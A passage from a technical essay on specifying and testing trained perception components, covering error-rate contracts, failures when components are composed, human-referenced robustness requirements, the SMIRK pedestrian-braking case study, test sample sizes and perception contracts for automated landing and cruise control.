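where $f(x)$ is the component's output for input $x$, $A$ is what the component assumes about its input and $G$ is what it guarantees about its output. *Computing GR(1) Assume-Guarantee Contracts* (2026) uses the same pair. For sorting, $A$ requires a finite list of items that the program can compare consistently, and $G$ requires that the output contain the same items in order. How often a list occurs makes no difference, and one valid list that comes out unsorted proves that the routine breaks its contract.

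DeepVisotron's promise is an average:

$$\sum_x D(x)\,\mathbf{1}[f(x) \neq y(x)] \;\le\; \varepsilon.$$

Here $D(x)$ is the probability of image $x$, $y(x)$ is the label people would give it, and $\mathbf{1}[\ldots]$ equals 1 when the component is wrong and 0 when it is right. *ScenicProver* (2025), which describes a framework for verifying systems with learned parts, defines the probability of satisfying a contract in much the same way, by adding up the probabilities of the runs that satisfy it. The promise is about $D$ because the formula includes it, and even for $D$ the supplier has only an estimate of the error probability, taken from a finite test set.

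The supplier can still make a weaker promise if the images change only a little. Let $D'$ describe the images in use, and suppose that $D$ and $D'$ never differ by more than $\delta$ in the probability they give to any set of images. If people would still label each image the same way, the error rate in use is at most $\varepsilon + \delta$. With $\varepsilon$ at 1% and $\delta$ at 30%, the supplier can promise only that the error rate won't exceed 31%, though the true rate could be far lower. But nobody can measure $\delta$ for photographs, because "any set of images" includes kinds that nobody has thought of.

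The two promises also behave differently when a programmer joins components together. Suppose the guarantee of the first component, $G_1$, implies the assumption of the second, $A_2$. Then

$$A_1 \Rightarrow G_1 \Rightarrow A_2 \Rightarrow G_2,$$

and the programmer has a promise about the pair without having opened either one.

Average error rates can also be combined, provided each rate applies to the inputs the component receives inside the finished system. If component $i$ errs on at most a share $\varepsilon_i$ of those inputs, the chance that at least one component errs is at most the sum of the $\varepsilon_i$. *Feature Interactions on Steroids* (Kästner, Kang and Apel, 2021) mentions that Apollo, Baidu's software for self-driving cars, contains 18 trained models. If each erred on at most 1% of its inputs, the bound would be 18%. But suppliers measure error rates on their own test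 sets, while inside the system one component works on the output of another, including its errors. The advertised rates therefore can't simply be added, and someone has to test the assembled system.

### A blender on a cake

In *On Human Intellect and Machine Failures*, Nushi, Kamar and colleagues (2016) studied a system that wrote captions for photographs using three trained components. A detector scored which of 1,000 common words applied to the picture. A language model, which had no access to the picture, turned the likely words into 500 candidate sentences. A ranker compared the sentences with the picture and picked one.

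For one photograph, the captioning system picked "A blender sitting on top of a cake", although there was no blender. The detector had proposed the word "blender" with a score of only 0.57. The language model should never have received the word, but it used it in an implausible sentence, which it placed 108th out of 500. The ranker chose that sentence despite the weak score.

Kästner and colleagues compare this with a program that computes taxes in three steps: income, deductions and the printed return. If the deductions are wrong only because the income was wrong, the deductions component worked correctly and the fault is in the income component. An engineer can locate the fault because each step has one correct output for each input. Nobody can specify which sentences the language model should produce from a list that wrongly includes a blender, so nobody can say whether it worked correctly.

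Another photograph showed a teddy bear on a keyboard, and the system captioned it as a teddy bear on top of a computer. The researchers corrected the detector's output by hand, removing "computer" and giving the remaining words full confidence. The caption got worse, now describing a person wearing glasses and holding a teddy bear. Kästner and colleagues speculate that the word "glasses" now had more weight and that the language model assigned a higher probability to a person in glasses than to a bear in glasses.

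Correcting an error in the tax program can also make a final result worse, if a second error had been cancelling out the first. But developers can find the second error by checking the program against its specification. The captioning system has no such guide to what needs fixing next.

Nushi and colleagues tested how much this matters overall on 1,000 photographs. They hired people online to correct the components' outputs and rate the captions, which let them measure the effect of a better component before anyone built it.

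| Component corrected by hand | Satisfactory captions |
|---|---|
| None | 57.8% |
| Detector, activities only | 57.1% |
| Detector, objects only | 69.1% |
| Detector, objects and activities | 68.0% |
| Language model | 59.3% |
| Ranker | 73.6% |
| All three | 86.9% |

Most corrections helped, so the teddy bear is an exception. The fall from 57.8% to 57.1% amounts to seven photographs and may well be chance. But the system was unpredictable. Its designers had expected work on the detector to help more than work on the ranker, and they were wrong. The whole exercise cost at most $1,850, which is cheap, but a new version of any of the three components could change the answer.

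Improving one component of a system can make later components perform worse, even after engineers retrain them. *Fixes That Fail* (Wu, Guo and colleagues, 2021) shows this in software that finds cars and pedestrians using a pair of cameras. One model estimates depth, and separate detectors use its estimates. A better depth model cut the error on its own test from 1.28 to 1.21, but the scores of two retrained car detectors fell, one from 39.91 to 38.75 and the other from 33.64 to 32.78 (out of 100, where higher is better).

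The likely cause is that the new depth model was more accurate for nearby points and less accurate for distant ones, and most cars are fairly far away. One pedestrian detector's score fell much further, from 34.42 to 27.64, even though its test covered only people within 20 metres. When the researchers also left distant pedestrians out of its training, the new depth model raised its score from 30.53 to 34.20. Engineers can sometimes find and repair the problem, but they first have to suspect it, and the depth model's own test had shown only an improvement.

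A vision-language model can now write the caption directly. *Beyond Monolithic Models* (2026) describes AI systems built around one large model as an extreme case of entanglement, where changing one thing alters others in ways that are hard to predict. A single model has no hand-offs between components to obscure which one caused an error. But it also lacks the readable word list that let the researchers see that the detector had proposed a blender.

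Many products still chain several networks together. Chowdhury and D'Souza worked on one that inspects railways, and they warn against assuming that the first component to fail visibly is at fault, because an earlier one may have passed on a subtle error that no check covered. Their method counts how often each component behaves incorrectly in the cases where the system fails. This gives engineers a place to start, but it measures only association, so a component that fails because it received bad input could score as highly as the one that caused the problem.

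### Ordinary specifications are weak too

Kästner and colleagues agree that trained components lack specifications in the traditional sense. But they retell the captioning story partly to argue that this doesn't set trained components apart from other software, contrary to what many readers would conclude from the story. They point out that strong formal contracts appear mostly in textbooks. A real software library comes with informal documentation that covers part of its behaviour and may omit side effects or memory use. Many components have no written documentation at all, and engineers have still built enormous systems out of them.

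They also describe cases in which every part does what its author intended and the combination still fails. WordPress, a program for running blogs, accepts add-ons from many authors. Suppose one add-on replaces the code "[:weather:]" with a forecast, and another replaces ":]" with a smiling face. If the smiley add-on runs first, it destroys the end of the weather code. Neither author made an obvious mistake, and it is hard to think of a contract that would have helped. If each add-on required an untouched blog post, no two could run together, and if each had to accept any changes other add-ons had made, its author could promise nothing useful about the result.

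Physical systems are harder to specify. A heater, a ceiling fan and an automatic window all affect the same air, so a full specification of any of them would need a model of the house and everything in it. Engineers work without one by testing the assembled system, keeping components from interfering where they can, and deciding in advance how to settle conflicts. When several parts of a self-driving car output different speeds, for instance, the software can always use the lowest.

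Much of this is right, and Bottou grants that software abstractions leak in practice. Ordinary software does not get its dependability from complete contracts. The engineering advice also applies to trained recognisers. A rule that a reviewer must confirm a gun alert before it reaches the police is a conflict rule of the same sort, and it applies whatever kind of image caused the false alarm.

The reply is weaker on what engineers can do after a failure. Once someone has noticed the smiling face in the weather code, engineers can easily state the cause, which is that the two add-ons look for overlapping text. A programmer can then check every other pair for the same conflict and set the order in which add-ons run for all future posts. Kästner and colleagues rely on something like this when they say that engineers can in principle supply a missing specification on demand. Nobody can supply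 one for the blender. Engineers can add similar photographs to the training data, but they have no definition of "similar", and retraining may change the answers to other photographs, a problem Sculley and colleagues call "Changing Anything Changes Everything".

A single error is also weaker evidence of a fault in a trained recogniser. One wrong tax return proves that the tax program has a bug, but one wrong label is consistent with a promised error rate of 1%. Suppose a buyer checks 100 images and finds three mistakes. A component with an error rate of exactly 1% would make three or more about 8% of the time, so the supplier can reasonably blame bad luck, or argue that the buyer's images differ from those in the test. Kästner and colleagues concede that nobody expects a model to find the right answer for every input, even where everyone agrees on what that answer is.

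They observe that the caption ranker may have learned to compensate for the other components' usual mistakes, which would make it a conflict rule that nobody had to write. This helps only while those mistakes stay the same. Sculley and colleagues warn that layers of learned corrections can end in an "improvement deadlock", where making any one component more accurate harms the whole system.

The written specifications for software and for trained recognisers differ in degree, in how complete they are. But it seems that nobody could write the missing part for a recogniser, at least for properties such as mousiness, and that would be a difference in kind.

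A trained recogniser can still promise more than an average. Bottou suggested selective classification, in which a component declines to answer some inputs, and conformal prediction, which returns a set of possible answers with a stated chance of including the right one. Miao, Darir and Mitra (2026), in *Correcting Learning-based Perception for Safety*, use "perception contracts", which bound a component's error tightly enough for a particular vehicle controller to stay safe. *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026) favours contracts that state probabilities or sets of possible values over ones that are either true or false.

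*Engineering Reliable Autonomous Systems* (2026) still lists machine-checkable contracts for components, including trained ones, as a direction for research. In *Architecting Self-Adaptive Systems with Learned and Symbolic Components*, Schuler proposes attaching a contract to each point where a trained component passes its output to ordinary software. The contract would record, for example, the output's age, the model version that produced it and what to do if a check fails. Schuler has designed the scheme but not yet built it. One planned test would replace a model with a new version whose output has the same format but whose errors occur in different places. An ordinary interface check would miss this change because it covers only the format.

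## Writing measurable requirements for a vision component

Nobody can define a car precisely enough for a program to apply the definition, but a buyer can still write a requirement that a tester can check. One way is to use people as the reference. Hu, Salay and colleagues (2022), in *If a Human Can See It, So Should Your System*, start from the rule that if a change to an image does not affect people's decision, it should not affect the component's either. For example, if frost covers part of a picture and people can still see the car in it, the component should still report the car.

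To turn this into a test, someone has to measure how much an image has changed and how much change people can tolerate.

### Measuring the change

Engineers usually make altered test images with software that has settings, such as how much brightness to add. These settings make poor limits for a requirement because the same setting affects different pictures differently. For example, extra brightness can reveal a car in a dark photograph but hide one in a bright photograph. Pixel-by-pixel comparison doesn't help much either, because it is a poor guide to how different two pictures look to a person.

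Hu and colleagues instead combined two existing measures of image quality. The first, VSNR, estimates whether a person could see the change at all, and is infinite if not. The second, VIF, estimates how much of the original's visual information remains. A VIF of 1 means perfect quality, and a higher value means that the change improved the picture. For an original image $x$ and an altered version $x'$, the visual change is

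$$\Delta_v(x,x') = \begin{cases} 0 & \text{if } \text{VSNR}(x,x') = \infty \text{ or } \text{VIF}(x,x') > 1, \\ 1 - \text{VIF}(x,x') & \text{otherwise.} \end{cases}$$

The scale runs from 0, for changes that do no harm, to 1. Two altered car photographs in the paper score 0.507 and 0.985.

The researchers chose the alterations using a checklist of 1,470 ways computer vision can go wrong. They dropped the entries that a single altered image cannot represent, including everything that happens over time, which left 954. Of 50 alterations in two software collections, 45 matched an entry, and 31 of those could vary smoothly in strength. They tested eight: frost, brightness, contrast, defocus blur, noise, compression and two kinds of colour change.

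### Two requirements and an experiment

The first requirement, correctness-preservation, concerns accuracy. Let $m_0$ be the component's accuracy on the original images and $m_{t_c}$ its accuracy on altered images with a visual change of at most $t_c$. The component passes if

$$m_{t_c} \ge m_0.$$

The second, prediction-preservation, concerns consistency. Let $s_{t_p}$ be the share of images for which the component gives the same answer before and after a change of at most $t_p$, and let $s_0$ be the same share for images that have barely changed. The component passes if

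$$s_{t_p} \ge s_0.$$

Nobody has to label the images for the consistency test, so a customer could run it on its own unlabelled footage.

A component can pass the accuracy test and fail the consistency test. Hu and colleagues illustrate this with three photographs and six brightened versions of them. ResNet50 correctly classified a third of the originals and a third of the brightened versions, so its accuracy did not fall. But it kept all its answers on the three least altered versions and changed one across the full six, so it failed on consistency.

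The limits $t_c$ and $t_p$ come from an experiment with about 2,000 people recruited online. Participants saw each image for 200 milliseconds and chose "car" or "not car". The researchers kept the exposure short to make the comparison with a machine fair. Nobody saw two versions of the same image. For each alteration, the researchers used 1,000 pairs of original and altered images, and five people judged each image, which gave 80,000 answers. They then sorted the pairs by visual change and found the point at which people's performance dropped significantly.

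For frost, that point was a visual change of 0.84 for accuracy and 0.91 for consistency. The requirement is therefore that the component's accuracy must not fall on frosted images with a visual change of up to 0.84, and that it must not change its answers more often on images with a change of up to 0.91 than it does on barely altered images.

These numbers apply only to one task and one kind of photograph. When the researchers repeated the experiment with a collection of low-resolution images, both frost limits were 0.61. Within a single collection the limits seem stable, since random subsets of 60% of the images produced similar curves. A buyer with a very different camera would have to repeat the experiment, but the 5,000 brief viewings of altered pictures needed for one type of alteration add up to less than 17 minutes of viewing time.

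### What the 13 models failed

Hu and colleagues tested 13 existing image classifiers on recognising cars, and none met the requirements with 95% confidence. Some shortfalls were tiny, such as when frost cut ResNet50's accuracy from 99.6% to 99.1%. The larger shortfalls were on the low-resolution images, where one model's accuracy fell from 99.5% to 94.1% with frost and from 99.4% to 91.3% with altered contrast. Another model ranked second out of seven for accuracy on compressed images but last for consistency, a weakness that a test of accuracy alone would have missed.

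The pass mark is very strict, so the overall result sounds worse than it is. The researchers estimate the loss of accuracy, add 1.645 standard deviations to allow for chance, and pass the component only if the total is zero or less. With noisy images, ResNet50 lost 0.45 percentage points with a standard deviation of 0.61, so it failed with a total of about 1.5 points. A component whose accuracy was truly unaffected would pass only about one time in twenty.

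The rule for people works the opposite way, because their limit is the point at which a loss becomes statistically clear. A component exactly as good as the participants would therefore usually fail. A buyer could fix this by allowing a small loss. An allowance of 1.5 points would have let ResNet50 pass the accuracy test for noise, but no reasonable allowance would cover a fall of eight points.

### Is human performance the right target?

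The main advantage of the human benchmark is that testers can pass or fail a component without defining a car. A supplier also can't easily blame a failure on the difficulty of the pictures, because people recognized what was in them at a glance.

Both requirements compare the component only with itself. In the brightness example, ResNet50 passed the accuracy test even though it got two out of three images wrong. A buyer would need to add a minimum accuracy on unaltered images, and the benchmark does not help in choosing that minimum.

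The requirements also cover only the eight alterations on the list. Software can imitate frost on a photograph fairly well, but none of the alterations adds an unfamiliar object or turns a familiar one on its side. Hu and colleagues acknowledge that they tested few alterations and kinds of object. They also treated every strength of alteration as equally likely, although heavy snow matters less to a car in the tropics.

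The benchmark may also be too lenient, as the contrast results suggest. People's answers became inconsistent at a visual change of only 0.28, so the benchmark doesn't require the component to be consistent beyond that point. But a driver at dusk needs a braking system that works in low contrast, partly because people see badly then. Reviewers are also least able to correct the component on these images. A buyer who relies on human review might reasonably set a higher standard where people perform poorly, and accept a lower one where a person with enough time would catch the error.

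### From one braking rule to six numbers

Requirements for an emergency brake could instead start from collisions, which matter more to a buyer than frost does. *Ergo, SMIRK is Safe* (Borg, Henriksson and colleagues, 2022) takes this approach for SMIRK, a braking system that runs only in a driving simulator. SMIRK's developers, from Swedish companies and research institutes, published the software and the full safety argument, which commercial suppliers rarely do.

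SMIRK's radar detects objects on a collision course. If a collision is less than four seconds away, a YOLO detector checks the camera image for a pedestrian. When it finds one, a second network, the anomaly detector, compares that part of the image with the training data and rejects the detection if the two look too different. If the detection also passes some simple rules, such as that a pedestrian can't be flying, the car brakes as hard as it can.

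The top requirement is that SMIRK shall brake if and only if a collision with a pedestrian is imminent. The developers held a workshop to identify what could go wrong, and found two hazards:

- **A missed pedestrian.** The harm could well be fatal, but the developers rated the driver's control as high, because the driver can still brake.
- **Ghost braking**, where the car brakes for no good reason. This can also be fatal, and the driver has almost no chance to counteract it.

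The "if" in the top requirement covers the missed pedestrian, and the "only if" covers ghost braking. From these the developers derived six measurable requirements for the component that recognises pedestrians:

1. Its accuracy is 93% for pedestrians within 80 metres.
2. It misses at most 7% of pedestrians within 50 metres.
3. It produces at most one false alarm per 1,000 images within 80 metres.
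4. In 99% of sequences of five consecutive frames, it misses no pedestrian within 80 metres in more than 20% of the frames, which means in more than one frame.
5. It places each pedestrian within 50 centimetres of the true position.
6. It processes at least ten images a second.

The component must also work for pedestrians of any size, appearance or upright pose. The requirements don't cover someone sitting or lying on the road.

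The operating conditions are limited to a single-lane country road in clear daylight, with the sun overhead, a top speed of 70 km/h, no other traffic and at most one pedestrian, who walks or runs in a straight line. The developers kept the conditions this narrow so that they could finish a complete safety argument, which still required 34 documents and other pieces of evidence.

### Why an average miss rate is not enough

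The fourth requirement may look redundant beside the second. It isn't, because a miss rate per frame gives no information about how the misses are spread. Suppose a component misses a pedestrian in 7% of frames. If the misses are independent, the share of five-frame sequences with two or more misses is

$$1 - 0.93^5 - 5 \times 0.07 \times 0.93^4 \approx 4.2\%.$$

If the component misses the pedestrian either in all five frames of a sequence or in none, 7% of sequences contain two or more misses. If it never misses twice in the same sequence, the share is 0%. The share is highest, at 17.5%, when misses always come in pairs. All three components meet the 7% per-frame limit, but only the one that never misses twice in a sequence meets the 99% rule.

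At ten frames a second, five frames last half a second, and a car at 70 km/h travels almost 10 metres in that time. A single missed frame delays braking by at most a tenth of a second, but a long run of misses may mean the car never brakes.

The sequence rule is still an average, so it too can hide a rare kind of pedestrian that the component always misses.

### How SMIRK did

Engineers who had not helped build the detector tested it on 208,884 simulated images. The pedestrians in the images were a businesswoman, a child and a male construction worker, none of whom had appeared in training. The limits and results for the first four requirements were as follows.

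| Measure | Limit | Detector alone | With anomaly detector |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy within 80 m | at least 93% | 96.1% | 94.4% |
| Misses within 50 m | at most 7% | 0.18% | 3.2% |
| False alarms per image within 80 m | at most 0.1% | 0.21% | 0.015% |
| Five-frame sequences with two or more misses | at most 1% | 0.13% | 2.3% |

The other two requirements caused no trouble. The largest position error was 12.8 centimetres, and the slowest image took 52 milliseconds.

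Neither version of SMIRK met all its requirements as written, although Borg and colleagues conclude that the system met them all. The detector alone produced twice the permitted number of false alarms. Adding the anomaly detector solved that but raised the share of bad sequences to 2.3%, above the 1% that the written requirement allows. The test applied a 3% limit instead, which the conclusion does not mention.

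Within 80 metres, the anomaly detector removed 307 false alarms but added 2,762 misses. Many of the remaining false alarms were harmless, because the test counted a detection as false if the box fitted the pedestrian badly, even though braking for that pedestrian would have been right.

The new misses were clustered. With the anomaly detector, SMIRK missed about 2% of the pedestrians within 80 metres. If those misses had been independent, about 0.4% of sequences would have contained two or more, but the actual share was six times higher.

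Of the 2,762 added misses, 2,546 were of the construction worker, presumably because nobody in the training images was dressed like him. All the added misses were within 50 metres. Each figure went through the same set of scenarios, so roughly 29,000 of the images at that distance show him, and the system missed him in about 9% of them. That is above the 7% limit, although the average for all three figures was well below it. Borg and colleagues checked the limit separately for children, whom they considered the most difficult group, and found a miss rate of 0.8%.

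Even the first requirement is unclear. The testers divided the number of correctly detected pedestrians by the number of all images, including those with no pedestrian, so a perfect detector would have scored only 96.3%. The reported score was 96.1%, but the same detector could have failed on a test set with more empty roads. A requirement therefore needs to state the formula as well as the percentage.

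Finally, the developers ran the complete system through 25 simulated encounters with pedestrians, and it started braking at the first possible moment in all of them. Two ended in a collision. In one, a pedestrian 20 metres ahead ran towards a car travelling at 16 metres a second, and the car had barely slowed when it hit the pedestrian. SMIRK passed these tests because the requirement is to brake, and braking can't always prevent a collision. In 13 further encounters with cones, cubes and similar objects, it never braked by mistake.

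### Connecting the numbers to crashes

The most important weakness is in how the developers chose the numbers, because no calculation connects a 7% miss rate to an acceptable number of collisions. They took the 93% from an example in published guidance and based the limits for misses and false alarms on earlier research. They then checked that the values were workable, first in a feasibility study and later by testing the whole system.

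Salay, Czarnecki and colleagues (2021), in *The missing link*, propose a way to make that connection. They start with a limit on crashes caused by perception errors. Then they list the situations in which such errors are dangerous, such as waiting to turn left across oncoming traffic, and work out which patterns of error would cause a crash in each. One such pattern might be missing an object within 20 metres in at least 30% of the frames. In simplified form,

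$$P(\text{crash}) \le \sum_i P(H_i)\; P(M_i \mid H_i)\; P(\text{crash} \mid H_i, M_i),$$

where $H_i$ is a dangerous situation and $M_i$ is the pattern of errors that matters in it. The list has to include every dangerous pattern, or the limit doesn't hold.

An example with invented numbers shows how this would produce a requirement. Suppose that a pedestrian steps in front of the car once every 10,000 kilometres, that a run of misses causes a crash half the time, and that the buyer accepts one such crash per 100 million kilometres. A run of misses may then occur in at most one in 5,000 encounters. If an attentive driver would prevent nine out of ten of those crashes, the limit rises to one in 500.

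So an assumption about the driver can change the requirement on the supplier by a factor of ten. SMIRK's hazard analysis makes such an assumption when it rates the driver's control over a missed pedestrian as high, but it gives no number. A buyer should insist on a number and on evidence that real drivers achieve it.

### What standards require

The standards SMIRK's developers worked with mostly prescribe a process rather than supply the missing numbers. ISO 26262, the established standard for safety in cars, covers hazards from equipment that malfunctions. A detector that misses a pedestrian usually hasn't malfunctioned in this sense, because it is running exactly as built. ISO 21448, known as SOTIF and still a draft when Borg and colleagues described it, covers hazards that arise without a malfunction.

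Under SOTIF, a developer writes requirements, analyses the risks and decides which are acceptable. For the unacceptable risks, the developer looks for the conditions that trigger them and either changes the product or shows by testing that it handles the known dangerous situations. The developer then searches for unknown dangerous situations and estimates how likely the remaining ones are. The process covers foreseeable misuse but not deliberate attacks.

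AMLAS, a method from the University of York for arguing that a learned component is safe, goes into more detail. It has six stages, from defining the component's role to testing it inside the finished product, and produced the 34 pieces of evidence for SMIRK. Its data stage led to requirements that a tester can check. For example, the training images must show pedestrians from 10 to 100 metres away, and no box drawn around a pedestrian may be more than 10% larger than necessary.

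Neither SOTIF nor AMLAS sets an acceptable miss rate. Borg and colleagues note that each organisation has to decide how to collect the evidence and argue that it is sufficient. They also mention ISO 8800, a standard on artificial intelligence in road vehicles that was then in preparation and now exists as ISO/PAS 8800.

### What practitioners find hard

SMIRK's developers controlled everything in their simulated world. *Requirements Engineering for Automotive Perception Systems* (Habibullah, Heyn and colleagues, 2023) reports on people who have to write requirements for real roads. It is based on group interviews with 19 practitioners from five companies, held between December 2021 and April 2022. *Automotive Perception Software Development* (Heyn, Habibullah and colleagues, 2023) uses the same interviews to study data and suppliers. The sample is small and comes from the Swedish car industry,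 so it is better evidence of what the problems are than of how common they are.

Edge cases, rare situations that ordinary data barely cover, came up in most of the interviews. One engineer pointed out that cars will face situations nobody has predicted, which human drivers handle well and neural networks don't. Teams can't safely stage many dangerous events to collect images of them, and without such images they struggle to make realistic simulations. Even footage with animals in it is hard to find. Several practitioners said they start with rough requirements and discover the rest through testing.

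A requirement that holds only in stated operating conditions also depends on detecting when the car has left them. Habibullah and colleagues report that this detection needs its own specification of what to detect and how accurately. SMIRK illustrates the difficulty. When its anomaly detector processed the whole image, it showed promise at detecting nightfall or heavy fog but could not pick out a strange object. The developers therefore restricted it to the area around a detected pedestrian. It now runs only after the pedestrian detector has found someone, so it gives no warning if darkness hides a pedestrian completely.

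Practitioners found requirements for data just as hard to write. One asked how to tell whether a dataset contains enough children and enough variety among them, and the interviews produced no agreed measure. Labels are also a problem because annotators resolve ambiguous cases differently, such as which lane a car is in during a lane change. In a workshop that Heyn and colleagues ran with 25 people from the industry, participants ranked inconsistent labelling as the most pressing annotation problem, well ahead of bounding boxes that were a few pixels off. Labelling errors affect the requirements because a component's measured error rate includes every case where the label was wrong and the component was right. SMIRK avoided the problem only because the simulator supplies each pedestrian's position.

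Someone then has to choose the numbers. One engineer described customers whose requirement was "I should never miss a single pedestrian, ever", which the engineer had to break down into feasible requirements for each component. Another wondered whether finding every object would be good enough if half the detections were false. Others said clients sometimes specify a precise accuracy and then send data that makes it impossible to achieve.

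These difficulties also affect commercial contracts. Carmakers traditionally send the same specification to several suppliers and pick the cheapest. According to Heyn and colleagues, this approach fails when neither side can define success in advance. One carmaker chose suppliers partly for their willingness to make changes without renegotiating commercial terms each time.

The operating conditions can also change during development. A safety engineer described a loop in which the team finds situations the system can't handle and limits the function until the remaining risks are acceptable. This is sensible, and better than claiming the system works everywhere. But it also makes the requirement easier to meet each time the component fails, and the driver has to handle every situation the team excludes.

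## Testing and enforcing the requirements

A limit on errors is useful only if somebody can check it, and stricter limits take far more test images. Suppose a buyer wants 95% confidence that a component errs on less than a share $p$ of images. The chance of an error-free test at that rate, $(1-p)^n$ for $n$ independent images, must then be no more than 5%, which gives

$$n = \frac{\ln 0.05}{\ln(1-p)}.$$

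To show with 95% confidence that a component makes fewer than one error in a hundred images, testers need 299 test images, and the component must get all of them right. A limit of one in a thousand requires 2,995 images, and one in a million requires about three million, again with no errors.

Good components can fail this test. One with half the permitted error rate would get through 2,995 images without a mistake only 22% of the time, and one with a tenth of that rate would do so 74% of the time. A buyer could allow one error, but would then need about 4,740 images for the same confidence. The images must also be ones in which the error being tested could occur. Testing a limit on missed guns, for example, takes 2,995 images that show guns, and pictures of empty corridors don't count.

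### Testing every combination of conditions

A careful buyer might want the limit to hold in every combination of conditions, not only on average. Ten yes-or-no conditions, such as night or day, rain or no rain, and a crowded or empty scene, make 1,024 combinations. Testing each combination to the one-in-a-thousand limit takes 2,995 images, or about 3.07 million in total.

Even that is too few for confidence in all the combinations at once. A component exactly at the limit for every combination would pass each test 5% of the time, so it would pass about 51 of the 1,024 by luck. Reducing the chance of any lucky pass to 5% takes up to 9,923 images per combination, or about 10.2 million in total.

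Collecting the images may be harder than processing them. If a combination occurs in one frame in 10,000, the buyer has to search about 30 million frames to find 2,995 examples.

Testers could use fewer images by covering only pairs of conditions. Six well-chosen combinations can cover every pair of settings for ten yes-or-no conditions, and testing them takes 17,970 images. This would catch a component that fails whenever it is both dark and raining. It could easily miss one that fails only when it is dark, raining and crowded, and nobody knows in advance how many conditions must combine to cause a failure.

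### When the assumptions fail

The formula assumes that the images are independent, and video frames are not. A camera that delivers ten frames a second produces three million in about three and a half days, but most of them are nearly identical to the frame before. A standard approximation from survey statistics estimates how many independent images they are worth:

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{1 + (m-1)\rho}.$$

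Here $m$ is the number of frames in each clip and $\rho$ measures how strongly errors within a clip are correlated, from 0 (unrelated) to 1 (identical results). With one-minute clips of 600 frames and $\rho = 0.9$, three million frames are equivalent to about 5,500 independent images. Finding no errors in them supports an upper limit on the error rate of roughly one in 1,850, far above one in a million.

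The same problem affects collections of people and objects. SMIRK's test had more than 200,000 images but only three pedestrian figures, so it was much weaker evidence of how the system would handle a fourth figure than you might expect from the number of images.

The other assumption is that the test images come from the conditions of use. A supplier who tests in summer has no sample from winter, and more summer images won't help. Staged scenes and simulators can supply rare combinations, but then someone has to show that the component responds to those images as it does to real ones. Even a test on the customer's own cameras covers only the period when the customer recorded the footage.

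Finally, a person has to know the right answer for each image. Labelling three million images at five seconds each would take more than 4,000 hours, or about two years of full-time work. If the annotators mislabel one image in a thousand, their labels can't verify an error limit of one in a million.

### Perception contracts

Engineers can reduce the amount of accuracy they need to demonstrate by first working out which errors the rest of the system can tolerate. A perception contract does this. Take a car that uses a camera to keep its distance from the car in front:

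1. Engineers choose a set of permitted outputs for every true situation. When the real gap is 50 metres, for instance, the component may report anything from 45 to 55.
2. They prove that the controller, the ordinary software that brakes and steers, keeps the car safe whichever of the permitted values it receives.
3. They check that the component's outputs really stay inside the set.

Li, Yang and colleagues (2023), in *Refining Perception Contracts*, write this with $x$ for the true state of the vehicle, $e$ for the environment, such as the light, and $o(x,e)$ for the component's output. The contract $M(x)$ is the set of permitted outputs in state $x$. It has to meet two conditions:

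$$\text{Conformance:}\quad o(x,e) \in M(x) \;\text{ for every } x \text{ and } e \text{ in the stated ranges.}$$

$$\text{Correctness:}\quad \text{the system stays in its safe region for any output in } M(x).$$

If both hold and the stated range includes every state the system can reach, the whole system is safe. This has the same "for every" form as a sorting routine's contract.

The two conditions conflict over how large the set of permitted outputs should be. The component can easily conform to a very large set, because almost any output is permitted, but no controller could stay safe with outputs that far from the truth. Shrinking the set makes the controller's task easier, but the component may produce outputs outside it.

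Engineers can prove correctness because it concerns the controller and the motion of the vehicle, which they can describe with equations. They have no such description of what a trained network does with every possible image, so they still have to test conformance on a sample of images.

### An automated landing

Li and colleagues applied the method to software that lands an aircraft using a camera. A neural network finds known points on the runway in each picture, and a geometric calculation uses their positions to estimate the aircraft's position and direction. The landing approach starts 2.3 kilometres from touchdown at a height of 120 metres. A flight counts as safe only if the aircraft stays within a series of regions that shrink towards the runway. The researchers ran the real perception code but simulated the flights, varying the brightness and the angle of the sun.

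To build the contract, the researchers sampled many positions and lighting conditions and recorded the software's estimates. They fitted a typical estimate for each position, then a radius around it containing a chosen share of the samples. A program then calculated everywhere the aircraft could go if the estimates stayed within that radius. Whenever some of those places were outside the safe regions, the algorithm divided the starting positions into smaller groups, removed the lighting conditions with the worst estimates, and fitted the contract again.

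After 12 rounds, the algorithm had a set of lighting conditions for which the proof worked. Surprisingly, it removed certain sun angles at nearly normal brightness, where glare hid the runway points from the network, but kept the same angles in dimmer light, where the sun made up for the dimness. Knowing these conditions may be more useful to a pilot than knowing an error rate, since a pilot can see where the sun is and take over before an approach into the glare.

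The researchers wanted at least 90% of estimates to fall inside the contract. The number of samples for this comes from a different formula, because they were estimating a share and not looking for zero errors:

$$n = \frac{-\ln \delta}{2\epsilon^2},$$

where $\epsilon$ is the permitted gap between the measured share and the true one, and $\delta$ is the risk that the gap is larger. With $\epsilon$ at one percentage point and $\delta$ at 0.1%, this gives about 34,500 samples. They used 40,000, and 92.4% of the estimates were inside. A gap of a tenth of a point would have taken about 3.5 million.

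The proof assumes that the aircraft's estimates are always inside the contract, but about one in 13 of the real software's estimates was outside it. The formula also assumes that engineers fix the contract before drawing the samples, but the algorithm fits the contract to the same samples it counts.

The researchers' 30 further simulated landings are therefore a valuable separate check. In these landings, 98.6% of the estimates were within the contract, but about 14 per landing were not. All 30 aircraft stayed in the safe regions, although one went somewhere the calculation had ruled out. In the lighting conditions that the algorithm had removed, 8 of 10 landings were unsafe.

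This is good evidence that the controller usually recovers from an occasional bad estimate. But the evidence comes from testing, not the proof, and 30 successes in a row are compatible with a failure rate as high as 9.5%. Li and colleagues got a similar result for a racing drone: all 20 flights were safe, even though the target was only 70% conformance. They acknowledge that their guarantees make sense only if the conditions in use have the same distribution as the ones they sampled.

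### Correcting estimates while driving

A perception contract gives the permitted outputs for a known state, but a moving car has only the output and has to infer the state. Miao and colleagues therefore reverse the contract. For an output $y$, they use

$$M^{-1}(y) = \{x \mid y \in M(x)\},$$

the set of all states that could have produced it. If the camera software reports a gap of 30 metres, for instance, the real gap might be anything from 22 to 35. When nothing in that range is dangerous, the controller carries on as usual. Otherwise it acts on the most dangerous state in the range, here 22 metres.

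In simulated tests of cruise control in different kinds of weather, the correction kept the car safe in 33 of the 45 scenarios (73%) in which the uncorrected system had become unsafe. It added only 2.8% to the journey time on average. The small delay matters because a car could also stay safe by braking all the time.

The researchers attribute the 12 remaining failures to conformance. They had trained another network on examples to estimate the range of possible states, and sometimes the true state was outside that range. Acting on the worst case in the range does not help if the real situation is worse. The method also depends on experts to list the environmental factors that matter, so it does not protect against any they omit.

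### Services that change after the test

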